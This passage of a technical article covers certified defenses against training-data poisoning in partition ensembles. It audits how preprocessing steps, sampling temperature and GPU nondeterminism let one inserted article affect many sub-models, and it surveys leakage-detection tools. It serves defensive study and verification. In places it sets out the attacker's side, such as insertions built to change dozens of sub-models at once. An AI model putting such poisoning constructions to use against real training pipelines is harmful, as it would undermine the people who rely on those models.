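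The allowance depends on how confident the sub-models are. At temperature T, the probability of each token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. If a sub-model assigns two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, it draws the second 16% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 6% of the time at 0.15. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, it draws the second about once in 130,000 tries at 0.25.

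With 20 sub-models, Ghitu and Wicker's rule certifies stability against nine changes only if all 20 votes agree. Nine poisoned votes could then reduce the lead to 11 to 9, and one more changed vote would produce a tie. If each of the 11 untouched sub-models had a 6% chance of drawing the other token, at least one would do so about half the time. But sub-models that uncertain would seldom all agree, so most of the unanimous votes in the experiment probably came from confident sub-models. The effect on the published percentages may be small but is not zero, and the proof does not bound it.

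Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw. A defender who wants to keep sampling can compute each token's seed from the sub-model's number, the prompt and the token's position. The sub-models should not share one stream of random numbers, because a poisoned sub-model that writes a longer phrase would use more of them and change the draws of the sub-models that sample after it.

Even at zero temperature, small arithmetic differences can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size as causes. The batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies with traffic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a finding by the AI company Thinking Machines that this variation is the main reason language-model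 services give inconsistent answers. A sub-model's vote can therefore depend on the server's other traffic.

Thinking Machines wrote GPU operations whose results do not depend on the batch size. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), these originally added 61.5% overhead, which LMSYS reduced to 34.35% in its own software while also supporting random sampling. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) combines such operations with a fixed GPU type, fixed software versions and a recorded seed, so that a repeated request gives exactly the same output. For a partition ensemble, the defender would have to fix all of these for every sub-model before the attacker could influence any of them.

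## Checking a whole pipeline for leaks

A leak in one step of a pipeline can pass to the next. To find the whole pipeline's sensitivity, an auditor starts from the raw data, lists what each step reads, and traces one inserted example through to the votes.

### A worked audit

Suppose a defender collects 60,000 news articles, keeps 50,000, and trains 250 sub-models to recognize an article's topic. The attacker can insert or remove any of the 60,000. For one test article, 150 sub-models vote "business" and 60 vote "sport", so G is 90 and the defender claims a radius of 45.

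In the table, a shard-local step reads data from only one shard. The last column gives the number of sub-models that one article could change if that step were the pipeline's only leak.

| Step | What it reads | Type | Sensitivity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strip formatting and capital letters | one article | per-example | 1 |
| 2. Keep the 50,000 articles with the best quality scores | all the scores, which come from a fixed model | shared | 2 |
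| 3. Choose a shard by hashing the text | one article | per-example | 1 |
| 4. Remove near-duplicates within groups of five shards | the text in five shards | shared | 5 |
| 5. Number the topics alphabetically | every label | shared | 250 |
| 6. Split the text into tokens | one article, and a tokenizer published before collection began | fixed in advance | 1 |
| 7. Give rare tokens more weight | token counts in the same five shards | shared | 5 |
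| 8. Scale the features | one shard | shard-local | 1 |
| 9. Train, with the shard number as seed | one shard, and a learning rate from an earlier project | shard-local | 1 |

The defender then counts the votes by DPA's rule, which does not change any sub-model. Steps 1, 6, 7 and 8 also apply to the test article, so each sub-model must use its own group's token weights and its own shard's scaling.

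Step 5 alone reduces the radius to zero. If the defender fixes the list of topics in advance, the largest number left in the table is 5. The remaining leaks combine, so the radius is lower than the 9 that this number alone would give.

### How leaks combine

A sub-model counts as changed if any step changes it, and it counts once however many steps do. Let R_j be the set of sub-models that one article can change through step j. The total is then at most the size of the union

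|R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₉|,

which may be much smaller than the sum of the separate sizes. Steps 4 and 7 each reach five sub-models, but they use the same groups, so together they still reach five.

Each R_j must include changes that earlier steps pass on. Suppose the attacker inserts a well-written article that hashes to shard 3. Step 2 keeps it and drops the lowest-scoring article, which was in shard 98. Step 4 may then remove near-duplicates of the new article from shards 1 to 5. It may also stop removing near-duplicates of the dropped article from shards 96 to 100. Step 7 then recomputes the token weights in both groups of shards. Ten sub-models can change, so s = 10 and the radius is ⌊90/20⌋ = 4.

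The radius also depends on how the shards are grouped. If step 7 grouped every fiftieth shard together (3, 53, 103, 153 and 203, for example), the ten changed shards could belong to ten different groups. One article could then change 50 sub-models, and the radius would be zero.

The table below shows the effect of each repair, assuming that the vote gap stays at 90 after retraining.

| Repairs | Sensitivity (s) | Radius |
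|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 |
| Fixed topic list | 10 | 4 |
| Fixed topic list and fixed quality threshold | 5 | 9 |
| Fixed topic list, with steps 4 and 7 inside each shard | 2 | 22 |
| All of these | 1 | 45 |

A label-flip attack needs a separate audit. Steps 2, 4 and 7 use only the articles' text, so with a fixed topic list and none of the other repairs, one flip changes one sub-model and the radius is 45 flips. This holds only if the defender waits until after step 7 to discard articles with unlisted topics. If the defender discards them before step 2, flipping a label to an unlisted topic such as "aardvark" removes an article, which can again change ten sub-models.

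### Inserting one article and rerunning everything

An audit on paper covers only the steps that the auditor knows about. A direct test can reveal others:

1. Run the pipeline from the raw articles and record a checksum of every sub-model. A checksum is a short code computed from data, and changing a single bit almost always changes it.
2. Run the pipeline again on the same articles.
3. Insert one article, run everything a third time, and compare the checksums.

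Each checksum should cover everything a sub-model uses at prediction time, including its token weights, scaling constants and topic numbers.

| Rerun without the insertion | Run with the insertion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All 250 match | One differs | No leak found |
| All 250 match | Several differ | A leak |
| Some differ | Several differ | Nondeterminism, which may hide a leak |
| All 250 match | None differs | The pipeline discarded the article, or the test reused old files |

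Occasional nondeterminism could produce the second row by chance. Repeating the run with the insertion helps distinguish this from a leak, because a leak should produce the same altered checksums again, while nondeterminism usually produces new ones.

All the runs need the same type of GPU and the same software release. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that exact repeatability generally does not carry over from one release to another. Exact matches are achievable within those limits. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained a heart-rhythm classifier in independent runs that produced identical checksums. This required fixing the starting weights and the batch order, as well as replacing a pooling operation that used atomic adds.

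If training can't be made deterministic, the defender can compare checksums of the data that each sub-model receives. This check catches leaks in steps 2 to 8 but misses those during training, such as a shared stream of random numbers. Because the check needs no training, the defender can try thousands of insertions.

To locate a leak, the defender can save a checksum for each shard after every step and look for the first step at which an untouched shard differs. For long training runs, Srivastava and colleagues speed up the search by arranging the checksums of saved models in a tree, where each parent is a checksum of its children. Two parties compare their trees from the top down, following the branch where the checksums differ, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 saved models.

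At the speed of Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 sub-models, the three runs would take about 7 GPU-hours.

### Why a passed test is not a proof

The unrepaired pipeline's true radius is zero, but a test with an ordinary business article would not show this. If the article's quality score is too low, no sub-model changes. If the score is high enough, usually ten change, which suggests a radius of 4. To find the true radius, the defender would have to add an article with a new topic or remove a topic's last article.

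More random tests help only a little. If 300 randomly chosen articles all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such articles would expose a leak, but an attacker doesn't choose at random and may find one of the exceptions. Zhao (2025), in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations*, points out that nobody can determine which inputs affect which outputs of a black box without trying every possible input. Proving that a pipeline has no leaks therefore requires analyzing its code.

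Insertions aimed at particular steps are more informative:

| Insertion | Leaks it may expose |
|---|---|
| An article with a new topic | Topic numbering |
| An extremely long article | Scaling ranges, shared random numbers, GPU scheduling |
| An article that quotes many others | Removal of near-duplicates |
| An article that repeats a token just below a cutoff | Vocabularies and frequency filters |
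| An article that sorts first | Shard assignment by position |
| A batch of similar articles | Rounding and other thresholds |

With a batch of r articles, more than r changed sub-models indicate a leak.

Because s is a maximum over all datasets, the tester can also prepare the dataset before the first run. One way is to use a construction that Debenedetti and colleagues designed to infer a hidden word. Suppose a pipeline deletes every sequence of 50 words that occurs more than once in the dataset. The tester writes a passage of 99 words and 50 short articles, each quoting a different sequence of 50 consecutive words from the passage. Any two quotations share at most 49 consecutive words, so all of them survive the first run. The tester then inserts the whole passage, which makes every quotation a duplicate. A hash would spread the 50 articles over about 45 of 250 shards, so this insertion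 should change about 45 sub-models.

### What existing tools detect

Most leakage tools look for a different fault, in which test data influence training and make a model seem more accurate than it is. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) reports that researchers have found this fault in 648 published papers. Some tools read the code, while others measure accuracy, trace records or block bad steps.

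*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents the tool closest to the audit above. The tool analyzes a program without running it and labels each operation "map" if it handles rows one at a time or "reduce" if it combines them. These labels correspond closely to per-example and shared steps. On 94 programs that the researchers had checked by hand, 40 of the tool's 41 warnings were correct, but it missed 19 of 59 leaks, six of which involved software libraries it didn't support. The researchers also made mistakes when checking by hand, and had to correct their first labels for 7 of 100 programs.

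This tool would probably give no warning on the news pipeline. Steps 5 and 7 combine only training articles, which is normal practice when the concern is test data. Steps 2 and 4 are filters, which Yang and colleagues treat as harmless, though they acknowledge in a footnote that a filter can technically leak information. A defender could adapt the method by treating one shard as the training data and the other 249 as test data, and by labeling filters that compare articles as "reduce". Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the same analysis into a code editor in *LeakageDetector 2.0* and added automatic fixes, but did not measure its detection accuracy again.

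Tools that look for inflated accuracy are even less suitable. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) demonstrates one on artificial medical data, where adding a feature derived from the labels raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.92. A mean shared between shards would not cause such a jump. The effect is tiny even when the mean includes test data. Roth reports that preprocessing before the split changed AUC by at most 0.005 in a study of 2,047 datasets.

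Lineage tools record which inputs contributed to each output. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, describes one that follows individual records through ordinary Python code, but it examines operations one at a time, and Grafberger leaves problems that span several operations to future work. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) tracks preprocessing in detail but does not extend to the trained model. Step 2 in the news pipeline poses another difficulty, because the inserted article contributes no text to shard 98 but still removes an article from it. Zhao's definition of "indirect influence" covers this case, since it includes any input that determines whether an output exists. Zhao proposes to detect such influence by altering small samples of the data, but has not evaluated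 the idea. A small sample could also miss a leak, since a limit of 50,000 articles has no effect on a sample of 100.

Roth's own software blocks the fault instead of searching for it. When the user splits the data, the software records a checksum of each part, and its training function rejects any data without such a record. It cannot control steps that users carry out by hand before the split. A version for partition ensembles could let sub-model 8 train only on data derived from shard 8 and a declared list of constants. None of these tools appears to have been tested on leaks between shards.

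### What a paper should report

For a reader to check a certificate, the paper should state:

- **The attack.** What can the attacker change, from what date, and at what stage? In the news example, a radius for the 60,000 collected articles is a stronger claim than one for the 50,000 that remain after filtering.
- **Every step from that stage to the vote.** The paper should give each step's inputs and type, as in the table above, and the source and date of each constant.
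- **The sensitivity, with a proof.** If the bound holds only for this dataset, the paper should also give the number of changes up to which it holds.
- **The vote counts for each test input.** If a reader finds a leak that raises s from 1 to 2, these are enough to recalculate every radius.
- **The conditions for an exact rerun.** These include the seeds, the rules for breaking ties, the type of GPU, the software versions and the deterministic settings.
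- **The tests.** The paper should say which insertions the defender tried, how many sub-models changed, and whether a rerun without an insertion matched.

The defender should also publish the code and, where possible, the data, with a checksum for each shard and each sub-model. For 250 shards, that is 500 checksums, or 16 kilobytes with SHA-256. A reader with the same type of GPU could then retrain a few sub-models and compare their checksums with the published ones.

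Donaghy and colleagues go much further with OPEN-1B, publishing a checksum for every training step so that many volunteers can each check a few steps. Computing these checksums reduced training speed on six machines by about 22%. A partition ensemble needs them less because its sub-models are small enough to retrain from the start. Matching checksums show that the published code and data produced the published models, but the radius still depends on the proof that s is correct.
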